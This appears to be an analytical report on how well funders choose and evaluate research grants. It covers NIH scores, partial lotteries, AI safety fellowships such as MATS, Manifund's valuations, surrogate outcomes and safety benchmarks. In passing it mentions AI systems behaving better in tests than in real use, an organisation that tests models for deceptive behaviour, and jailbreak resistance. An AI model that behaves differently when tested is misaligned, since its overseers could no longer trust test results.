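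However, an LLM that simulates people's answers realistically may still estimate treatment effects poorly. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated 59,508 participants in a climate-psychology experiment across 62 countries. The simulated answers matched real people's about as well as simple regressions did, but the estimated treatment effects were off by about 9 percentage points, roughly twice the regressions' error. Li and Ji used small, older models, so the size of this error is weak evidence about current ones. But choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate, so their warning against treating realism as evidence of accuracy still applies.

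Machine-learning experiments are a closer comparison for research funding. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, ran the changed programs, and asked five models to predict the new scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change 82% of the time. Its predictions and the actual results shared 49% of their variation (R² = 0.49).

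The square root of R² gives a rough idea of how useful such predictions are. If predictions and results both follow bell curves, it equals the gain from picking the top-ranked idea as a fraction of the gain from picking the idea that is actually best, with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5, this is √0.49, or 70%. With an R² of 0.25, it would still be half.

Opus 5.5's predicted changes were, if anything, slightly too large. Bansal and colleagues' figures imply that results changed by about 0.8 for each unit of predicted change (the R² of 0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61), which is the ratio someone choosing between ideas needs to know. The study concludes instead that the models underestimate large changes, because when a score rose by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted a rise of about 1.2. But any sensible forecaster with incomplete information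 would show a gap like this, because their predictions vary less than the results.

Choosing between real proposals is probably harder than this test. The researchers had asked that half of the ideas make the score worse, but grant applicants all propose something they hope will work. These experiments also produce a score soon after training ends, while the value of a research grant may take decades to become clear.

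### What grant scores predict

In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the best-known evidence that grant reviewers can predict success, a study of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after they adjusted for the applicant's record and institution.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The original data included grants with scores too poor to win funding today, so Fang and colleagues kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant was picked at random from the more-cited half and another from the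 less-cited half, the probability that the more-cited grant had the better score (the area under the curve, or AUC) was 54%, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

Both findings can be right, partly because of a problem called restriction of range. A test predicts less well among the people it was used to select, because their scores are similar. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.4 with later success across all applicants, and so explain 16% of the variation in success (0.4 squared). If scores follow a bell curve and a funder supports only the top fifth, the correlation among funded projects drops to about 0.2 and the share explained to 4%, even though the reviewers are just as good at scoring applications.

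For this reason, according to Wang's study of rejected conference papers, *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) argued that a correlation among funded grants is not a valid test of peer review. But restriction of range may not explain everything. Applying the same bell-curve arithmetic in reverse to Fang and colleagues' result suggests that scores would explain only around 4% of the variation across all applicants. Other assumptions would give a higher figure, and nobody can check these assumptions directly because most of the rejected projects never happened.

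A score that explains only 1% of the variation can also go with a large difference in average citations. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point of worse score was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. A grant scoring 10 points worse would have had about 96 fewer citations on average, when the typical grant had about 128. The score explains so little of the variation because citations vary enormously for other reasons. Some of the 96 may be an artefact, since papers get more citations than they used to and recent grants tend to have better scores because the NIH has become more selective.

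Reviewers also disagree with each other. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 NIH applications and found essentially no agreement about which were better. Those applications were all good enough to win funding eventually, so restriction of range affects this result too. Studies that use whole pools of applicants find more agreement, but also a lot of luck. Wang describes an Australian competition with 2,705 applications, for which researchers simulated drawing different reviewers. They found that 59% of the 620 funded proposals would sometimes have missed out on funding.

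Discussion doesn't reliably make review panels agree more. When two panels scored the same 65 proposals, their scores after meeting agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. In a study of 280 applications, reviewers' average score predicted a funding board's decisions better than a single reviewer's score did (AUC of 0.75 versus 0.62), but using more than four reviewers added little.

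The conference papers Wang studied partly avoid the restriction of range, because rejected papers, unlike rejected projects, usually still exist and can be cited. Choosing among the rejected papers by the panel's average score picked out better-cited papers than choosing at random, however many extra places Wang allowed. So reviewers' scores do contain information about work below the cutoff, at least when reviewers can read the finished paper.

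AI may be changing how much a written proposal reveals about the applicant. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined proposals from two American universities. The same scientist was about 4 percentage points more likely to win an NIH grant when using much more AI to write the proposal. Among NIH grants nationally, more AI use was associated with about 5% more papers but no detectable increase in highly cited ones. There was no such pattern at the National Science Foundation. These are correlations, but they are consistent with reviewers rewarding polished writing.

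### Choosing AI safety researchers and proposals

The most detailed evidence from AI safety comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and it made about 120 offers. MATS (2026) analysed applications from five rounds and, where it could, compared them with the ratings mentors later gave their fellows.

According to its summary, application features explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The figures for three rounds were 8%, 34% and 26%, so 25% is closer to the average than the maximum, and the true figure could be quite different. By the square-root rule, a predictor that explains 25% of the variation would still capture about half the benefit of perfect foresight.

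Mentors' ratings are a rough measure of success. A single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation in mentors' ratings of separate qualities, so a fellow whom a mentor liked tended to score well on everything. If half of the variation in ratings were noise, no selection process could explain more than the other half, and explaining 25% would be a respectable result. Mentors also give these ratings during or soon after the fellowship, long before anyone knows whether the research was useful.

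A coding test predicted who would get into MATS, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78, but its correlation with mentors' later ratings was close to zero. MATS found this pattern in three rounds, and its analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. However, the near-zero correlation may reflect restriction of range. Fellows with poor coding scores presumably got in because something else about them impressed the selectors, so they would tend to be stronger in other ways, which could hide a real benefit of coding skill. Still, the result suggests that the test is little help in choosing among people who would be strong candidates anyway.

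The same data show that a measure can predict less well among applicants who have already been selected. An overall score for each application had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whether any mentor would rank the applicant, but 0.68 among those who reached the final stage. The first figure overstates how well the score predicts, because MATS used the score to decide who went through, and mentors could only rank those who did. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports a smaller drop, from 0.646 to 0.612, for a question that asked applicants to rank the risks from AI.

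| Predictor | What it predicted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH score, within the best 20% | Above-median citations | 0.54 |
| NIH heart institute's ranking, 6,873 funded grants | A paper in the most-cited 10% | 0.52 |
| Average of several reviewers' scores | A funding board's decision | 0.75 |
| MATS coding test | Admission to MATS | 0.70–0.78 |
| MATS overall score, final stage | Any mentor ranking the applicant | 0.68 |

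Scores predict selectors' decisions much better than they predict projects' results. Selectors often see the scores or look for the same qualities, so a high AUC for predicting admission is weak evidence that a process picks the right people.

AI models have done worse at judging safety proposals than at predicting experiments. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the model's 95% interval is about 50% to 70%, so it did clearly worse than the human estimate and was only just distinguishable from guessing.

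When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Random guessing would often score 45% on a test this short, so a score slightly below half doesn't necessarily mean that a model tends to favour bad proposals. But general improvements in AI had evidently not made models better at this task. The labels also record experts' opinions, so a model could match all of them and still be unable to tell which projects would succeed.

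### Partial lotteries

If rankings near the funding line are mostly noise, careful ranking there achieves little. Suppose a funder has 20 grants left for 40 proposals of similar quality, and reviewers' scores explain 1% of the variation in the value of those proposals. By the square-root rule, ranking them captures only about 10% of the possible gain over drawing lots, and reviewers may spend days on it. In a partial lottery, reviewers identify the clearly good and clearly weak proposals, and the funder draws lots among the rest.

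New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a random draw to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Reviewers check only whether a proposal is viable and potentially transformative, and every proposal that passes goes into the draw. The British Academy adopted a similar system in 2022 for its small grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. In both schemes, every proposal that passes review has the same chance of funding, however strong it is.

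The Swiss National Science Foundation uses random selection more sparingly, to choose among proposals near the funding line that its panels cannot tell apart. Rachel Heyard and colleagues (2022) proposed a statistical method for identifying these proposals. Their model adjusts for disagreement between reviewers and gives each proposal a range of plausible ranks. The foundation would fund those clearly above the line, reject those clearly below it, and draw lots among those whose range crosses it.

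Researchers have so far mostly measured attitudes to lotteries. In a survey by Liu and colleagues (2020), cited by Wang, applicants to the Explorer Grants favoured the lottery by roughly two to one. Most also said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications, which suggests that it neither encouraged careless proposals nor saved applicants time. The British Academy has reported a wider spread of winners across institutions and ethnic backgrounds, but this is a comparison over time, and a change in who applied could explain some of the difference.

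There is much less evidence on whether lotteries lead to better or worse research. The schemes are small and fairly recent, and their winners' most important results may be years away. But a lottery creates a fair comparison group of unfunded applicants, which most grant programmes lack.

Critics of lotteries worry most about losing reviewers' expertise. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could identify the best 20% of applications and draw lots among them, and *Research Funding* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) made the full case for a modified lottery. Yet in their own data, funding the better-scoring half of that group would have yielded nearly 50 more citations per grant than funding a random half. Some of that difference may reflect changes over time or the applicants' fame. But if any of it reflects better projects, a lottery across the whole 20% would lose some value. The loss would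 be greater if a few projects account for most of the value and reviewers can sometimes recognise them. A narrow draw like the Swiss one, which funds the strongest proposals outright, avoids most of this loss.

Luck already decides many scientists' careers when a different set of reviewers would have chosen different winners, so a draw would not introduce luck for the first time, though opponents also object to it as unfair. A draw treats applicants near the line equally. It can also keep reviewers' prejudices out of the final choice, though not out of the first stage, where the same reviewers decide who enters the draw. In surveys that Wang cites, scientists generally reject pure lotteries but accept a draw once reviewers have screened the proposals. How much funders screen should depend on how well reviewers can tell the proposals apart, which may differ between a £10,000 history grant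 and a large medical project.

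## What is known about the results of AI safety grants so far?

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, by accident or through misuse. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them under human control as they become more capable.

A few foundations and donors supply most of the grants. A 2026 compilation of funders, many of whose figures are best guesses from public information, expects their spending to roughly triple in a year:

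| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

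These funders sometimes pass money through one another, so adding up the columns would count some of it twice. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers only the grants it has made public. Longview's 2026 figure assumes that the second half of the year will match the first.

Governments have also begun to fund this work. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, whose partners include Canadian and Australian agencies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute reported that it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60 to share £27 million. It planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute named the first grantees only in February 2026, so it is too early to expect results.

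The institute also runs a smaller Challenge Fund. According to its *Grants* page, applicants should propose research that would not happen without the funding, and the institute pays grantees monthly as they report on milestones. Those reports show whether grantees are delivering what they promised. It is harder to check whether the research would have gone ahead anyway, and applicants have an incentive to say it wouldn't.

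### Reviews of individual grants

The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them in AI safety. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched the web for evidence of the outcomes of 23 grants, totalling about $804,000, at least two years after the fund made them.

| Sempere's rating | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
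| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. If all six grants with little information had also done so, the figure would be 74%. Follow-up enquiries showed that some of these grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, though Sempere had at first been inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest.

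The ratings compare each project with what one reviewer expected of it, not with what would have happened without the grant. One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine from the two years after it averaged 107,000. But the channel might have grown anyway, and Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters. Sempere noted that the grant's value depends mostly on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, which nobody had measured.

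Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better than the others. This could mean the fund should back people with experience. But people who had been doing the work unpaid may have been the most likely to carry on without a grant, so the grants could have made the least difference to the projects that look most successful.

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, ran a competition that funded 37 AI safety research projects, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1.186 million. In *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy's staff tried to identify which projects would not have been funded without that contribution. About eight had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight were going fairly well and two had made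 less progress than expected.

These eight projects are a better starting point than all 37, because the extra money probably paid for them. Even without that money, the institute might have funded some of them by making other grants smaller. Open Philanthropy also considered what grantees would have done without the competition. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and these grantees were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway. At least some of the six policy and strategy projects were also somewhat likely to have happened anyway. Nine other projects looked both promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition.

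The Future of Life Institute reported that its grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought its own money had added relatively little to those totals, since the grant competition would have gone ahead without it. It had also become more worried that researchers were describing work they already planned as AI safety research. If so, that money was fungible and may have changed little. Open Philanthropy's review is unusually candid, but it relies on the funder's own judgement of projects it had not examined in depth.

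### Surveys and career histories

Many funders pay for training instead of particular research projects, and the organisations that provide it usually report how many alumni go on to work in AI safety. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, has surveyed its alumni more than once, and an earlier survey drew 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and someone who answered "possibly" may think the publication would probably have happened anyway.

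In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that the stipend made little difference to them. One critic took this as a sign that MATS attracts people who would have entered the field anyway. That may be right, but the survey is weaker evidence for it, because people might also work unpaid for a good mentor they couldn't find elsewhere.

People with good news are also more likely to answer a survey. Suppose 80% of the alumni who replied were working in AI safety, but only 50% of those who did not. With a 46% response rate, the figure for all alumni would be 64%.

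A later survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that it overrepresents engaged and successful alumni, and recommends treating the results as a rough upper limit on what the programme achieved. The employment figures are also inconsistent. The results by cohort imply that 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), but the accompanying summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50 to 80% or more. Even if the two categories overlap, a reliable placement rate can't be calculated from these figures.

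The alumni's explanations of how MATS helped may be more useful. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills should improve someone's research wherever they work. A stronger CV or a reference may help the field by getting good people into the right jobs, but it may also just get someone a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have had.

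AI Safety Camp, which puts people into small research teams for a few weeks, commissioned an outside assessment. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) traced 101 people who had attended three of its online camps. Twenty-one of them first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp projects. After excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, Holton and Yagudin judged that eight of the 101 had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

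A survey of the camp's alumni got 24 replies. Four people (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp had not been pivotal for anyone who did not reply, the rate would be four out of 249, or 1.6%.

The assessors settled on 5 to 10% as the most reasonable range. A camp for 100 people cost between $60,000 and $300,000, which gave a range of

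$60,000 ÷ 10 = $6,000 to $300,000 ÷ 5 = $60,000

for each new researcher. The summary uses the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000, and AI Safety Camp later quoted those figures in an appeal for donations. With the 1.6% rate, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000. That rate is probably too low, since some of the people who ignored the survey must have benefited. But the 5 to 10% could easily be too high, because people who sign up for an AI safety camp are already trying to enter the field, and the assessors had no record of what similar people did without it.

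Two directors of the assessment firm had attended the camp, and they and the camp's organisers commented on the report before publication, although the lead assessor worked independently. Holton and Yagudin disclose all this, along with the figures less favourable to the camp. Holton had expected to find that nearly everyone was heading for AI safety work anyway, and was surprised by how many people credited the camp with changing their path.

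In *2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot Impact compared its students' careers before and after its course. From application forms, it judged that 18 of the 342 people it accepted (5%) were already working on AI safety. It then looked up all 342 online to see how many were doing so later. The course cost about £440 per student, so it would have been good value even if it changed few careers. But people often take a course like this because they are already considering a career change, so some may have moved into AI safety without it. For comparison, BlueDot could also have looked up the 108 of its 450 applicants who did not get an offer.

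An analysis of 647 alumni of nine AI safety fellowships found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. If each fellowship counts a person's later job among its results, adding up the programmes' placements counts that job more than once. About 30 of the alumni were working at frontier labs outside the safety teams, by a rough estimate from the same data. Donors who think those labs are making AI more dangerous might consider some of these jobs harmful.

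### Valuing a grant by later funding

Manifund gives budgets to individual experts, who choose which projects to support. In August 2023 four of them gave a total of $143,200 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside AI models during training. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early grant like an investment in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's funding and compares this with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

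$160 million × 20% = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

$143,200 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

Manifund concludes that this one grant more than repaid the $5.2 million that it had distributed through its experts.

The calculation is circular, because it counts another funder's spending as the grant's impact. Coefficient Giving's $160 million is the cost of work that Resolution has mostly yet to do. If Resolution had raised twice as much to carry out the same plans, Manifund's measured impact would double, although the work would be less cost-effective. A start-up's valuation at least depends on the profits that investors expect. The size of Coefficient Giving's grant is some evidence of the work's value, since the funder presumably thought the work was worth at least that much. But that is one funder's forecast, and the earlier grants may have influenced it. Earlier awards seem to have influenced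 reviewers in the same way when Dutch scientists who won one grant went on to win more.

The $7.6 million figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. If Timaeus deserved less than about 14% of the credit for Resolution's funding, instead of 20%, the grant's value would no longer cover the $5.2 million. The calculation also leaves out dilution, which shrinks early investors' stakes as a company sells new shares. Timaeus and then Resolution raised money in each of the next three years. If each year's fundraising had sold a fifth of the organisation, the value of Manifund's stake would have shrunk by about half, to about $3.9 million.

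An earlier review for Manifund was more cautious about what the money had changed. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, thought that Timaeus would probably have got its other funding anyway, and credited the early grant with helping it start several months sooner and with more security. The founder of Timaeus agreed that the grant had saved months and thought it had played a significant role in winning later funding. In simplified form, the value of the grant is then

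p × value of Timaeus + (1 − p) × value of starting a few months earlier

where p is the chance that Timaeus would never have started without the grant. If p is small, most of the $7.6 million disappears, even if Timaeus turns out to be extremely valuable.

Manifund defends its focus on such cases in a 2026 fundraising post. It argues that a few successes can prove a programme's worth because a few grants produce most of the value. One very large success could justify hundreds of failures. But among hundreds of grants, a few recipients will probably grow a great deal whether or not the funder chose well. The funder also has to show that it caused the success.

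Some of Manifund's other examples have better evidence than later funding. A $190,000 grant paid consultants to help write 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. The questions became a standard test for methods that make AI models forget such knowledge. Smaller grants supported software that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the inside of models. People use the test and the software, which shows that the projects produced something they wanted, although somebody else might have built similar tools.

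Several programmes can claim the same success. Manifund estimates a tenfold return on its $335,000 in grants to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's founder has said it would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organisers list two founders and four employees of Apollo among their alumni. These claims could all be true if Apollo needed help from each programme, but a donor who added them up would count Apollo several times and overestimate what the field gets for its money.

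### The audit of talent programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in the field audited what 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot, had published about their results.

| What the programme has published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
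| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its headline figure | 2 |

The most impressive numbers were often the least explained. LASR Labs, which runs a research programme, stated in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, claimed that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or giving the number of graduates. The audit found that an outsider could not tell how much difference these programmes make, even though donors have put at least $70 million into such programmes. It did not find that any of them fail.

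A placement rate does not show whether alumni would have got their jobs without the programme, or whether employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Suppose that 80 of 100 fellows get jobs in AI safety, that 24 of them would not have done so without the fellowship, and that employers would have filled 18 of those 24 jobs equally well with other candidates. The programme then has an 80% placement rate but has added the equivalent of about six researchers.

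The number of jobs that would have gone to someone equally good anyway depends on which kinds of people the field is short of. One review estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and suggests that senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers are scarcer. If so, training another junior researcher adds less than it would if employers were struggling to fill junior posts. The audit found almost no evidence from employers on this.

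One of MATS's leaders replied that better evaluations exist but are not public. The leader said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact, and had probably done the same for its other large grantees. Coefficient Giving's staff know the research well, so they may judge the results better than an outside evaluator who doesn't. But choosing good grants and measuring their effects are different skills, and outsiders can't check whether the investigations used a credible comparison. Other programmes can't learn from them either. The MATS leader agreed that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be better, but thought it would be hard to hire people with enough expertise in AI safety.

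In the same reply, MATS objected that it mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, so it need not be the only reason they get there. In its earlier survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Those months could matter a great deal if dangerous AI systems are only a few years away, but the figures rely on alumni's own estimates of when they would have published otherwise. MATS also argued that its strongest fellows would have gone elsewhere if they had had a better option. That suggests MATS was their best option, but it doesn't show how much better it was than the next one.

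Other readers pointed out that selection can itself be useful, because an employer with little time to recruit may learn a lot from a candidate's acceptance to a competitive fellowship. The auditor accepted that some of what looks like selection bias in the fellows' careers would then be a real service to employers. The value of that service would depend on how much time and money employers save, and fellowships might provide it more cheaply by sharing their lists of strong applicants.

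The audit also prompted ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps and was not among the 17, to publish an assessment it had already used in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment gives a survey response rate, an estimate for people who did not reply, the full cost per outcome and the main caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after running the bootcamps but before surveying its alumni. It has no comparison group yet, but plans to include one for its next cohort. Each bootcamp costs about €30,000 and takes around 20 of 130 to 150 applicants.

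### How funders choose

A critic who used to run an AI policy group argues that the problem begins with how funders choose grants. The critic says that the five largest institutional funders of AI safety judge most policy grants informally, without written criteria, and that almost none of their staff have made grants outside the effective altruism movement. The critic had helped to run competitions for homelessness funding, in which a rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the number of flats it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Applicants knew the scoring in advance and could see afterwards why they had won or lost.

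The critic has a stake in how funders treat policy groups, but says that none of the funders' corrections to a draft changed its main point. The UK AI Security Institute used a more formal process for the Alignment Project. It judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, then sent the shortlisted proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board.

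The main reason for a funder to write down its criteria and expectations is that doing so makes later evaluation possible. Sempere had to rate grants against expectations that the fund had often explained only partly. If a funder records what it expects a project to achieve and what it thinks would happen without the money, someone can check both predictions two years later. Written criteria may not do much to improve the choice of projects. The NIH has scored proposals formally for decades, and among its better-scoring grants, the scores are poor predictors of later citations. A points system can also push applicants towards whatever is easiest to count.

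In *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), Coefficient Giving predicts that each dollar of the $13 million it awarded to career programmes will produce about $5,500 of social benefit, though it describes its estimates as early and uncertain. The 2026 call covered global health and animal welfare as well as risks from AI. Coefficient Giving also found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked their own results, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards.

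## What could count as a measurable gain in AI safety?

Before funders can set common standards for tracking results, they have to decide which results matter. Most donors to AI safety want to lower the risk of a catastrophe, such as people losing control of an AI system or using one to build a biological weapon. A research grant can do that only through a series of steps:

| Step | What an evaluator can observe | What can go wrong |
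|---|---|---|
| The grant supports a researcher | Payments, hours, new staff | The researcher would have done the work anyway |
| The researcher finds something out | Papers, code, tests | The finding is wrong, or a rival was about to publish it |
| A developer uses the finding | Public statements, downloads of open software | Developers keep many training methods secret |
| The developer's systems become safer | Test results, reported incidents | Systems behave better in tests than in use |
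| The risk of catastrophe falls | Almost nothing | Developers respond by releasing more dangerous systems sooner |

If each of the five steps had an even chance of succeeding, only one grant in 32 would lower the risk. Even a grant that had produced a sound finding would have only a one in eight chance of lowering it.

The last step is almost impossible to observe in time. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of a decade without one is about 90%. If research halves the risk, the chance rises to about 95%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the research had worked, so evaluators need a surrogate outcome, which is an early, measurable result used in place of a later one.

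### Good and bad surrogates

For a surrogate to be valid, the treatment (here, the funding) has to affect the final outcome only through the surrogate, and the link between the surrogate and the outcome has to be known and stable.

Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, is a good example. By the late 1990s combination therapy had made HIV-related illness much less common, so it was no longer feasible to test every new drug by waiting for patients to fall ill or die. Researchers pooled data on more than 5,000 patients from several trials to see whether they could measure viral load instead. *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements*, guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, reports that patients whose viral load fell early in treatment were less likely to become sicker or die. This held across different drugs and stages of the disease. The FDA could therefore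 approve drugs based on 24 to 48 weeks of viral-load data.

Another HIV measure, the CD4 count, was much less reliable. It counts the immune cells that the virus destroys and predicts well which patients will become ill. But in a large trial of the drug zidovudine in people without symptoms, treatment changed the count without affecting the disease's progress or deaths (*Surrogate endpoints*, reported in the early 1990s). Later, doctors tried adding interleukin-2, which makes these cells multiply. CD4 counts rose, but two trials with 4,111 and 1,695 patients found no clinical benefit (*Incomplete Immune Recovery in HIV Infection*). Serious adverse events were also more common with interleukin-2 (*Continuing or adding IL-2 in patients treated with antiretroviral therapy*).

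So a measure can predict who will do badly and still be a poor guide to whether a treatment helps. Researchers could find this out only because trials had recorded both the count and what happened to the patients.

### The surrogate index

Several early results together may capture a long-term effect better than any one of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them using two datasets. One comes from the new programme and covers only its early results. The other covers different people, for whom researchers have seen both the early results and the long-term outcome. The second dataset shows how much weight each early result deserves. In the simplest version:

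predicted long-term effect = w₁ × effect on result 1 + w₂ × effect on result 2

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older data, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The predicted effect on the chance of finishing school is then 4 percentage points (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1).

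Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a Californian job-training trial that followed people for nine years. In Riverside, training raised the average employment rate over the whole period by 6.4 percentage points. The gain over the first year and a half was 11.7 points, but it later faded. Using that first year and a half of Riverside data, and weights from 13,725 people in three other parts of California, the surrogate index put the nine-year gain at 6.1 points.

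That is very close, but the researchers already knew the long-term results. The index gave 4.2 points with nine months of data and 1.1 with three, and an evaluator without the long-term results could not have known how many months were enough. People in Riverside also did slightly worse in the long run than people elsewhere with the same early record, so the link between early and long-term results was not perfectly stable. If the early results might miss part of the effect of training, the data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues therefore propose that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in many past programmes.

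The index can also mislead when something unmeasured drives both the early and the late results. For example, motivated people may both find jobs quickly and keep them. A programme that pushes everyone into a quick job without making them more motivated would look better than it is. The early measure can even improve while the long-term outcome gets worse, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox.

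For AI catastrophes, nobody has the second dataset, which would cover past research programmes and record both their early results and how much each one changed the risk. Funders could build an index for a nearer-term outcome, such as whether developers still use a method three years later, but they would still have to rely on judgement to estimate how that outcome affects the risk of catastrophe.

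### Papers, jobs and adoption

Papers and citations are the easiest results to count, but they fail the first condition badly. A researcher can reduce risk without publishing a paper, by privately warning a developer about a flaw. A widely cited paper may also do nothing for safety, since citations show only that other researchers found it useful for something. Counting "safety papers" adds another problem, because the label is easy to apply. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) warns that researchers have an incentive to describe ordinary work on making AI more capable as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry about applicants to the 2015 grant competition.

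Job placements are closer to the work itself. But even if alumni surveys were reliable, a job in the field would not show that the person's work makes AI systems safer.

Adoption by a developer is better evidence. Developers know their own systems well, and adopting a bad method wastes their engineers' time. But they mostly adopt methods that improve their products, and a method can do that without lowering the risk of catastrophe. Adoption could also raise the overall risk. For example, a better filter against dangerous requests might work as intended but persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

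### Benchmark scores

Funders have paid for many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. By one outside count, evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the $28 million in technical AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had published for 2024 by that autumn.

Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score. A correlation of 100% would mean the benchmark and the score ranked the models identically. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

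| Benchmark (higher scores mean safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that elicit harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
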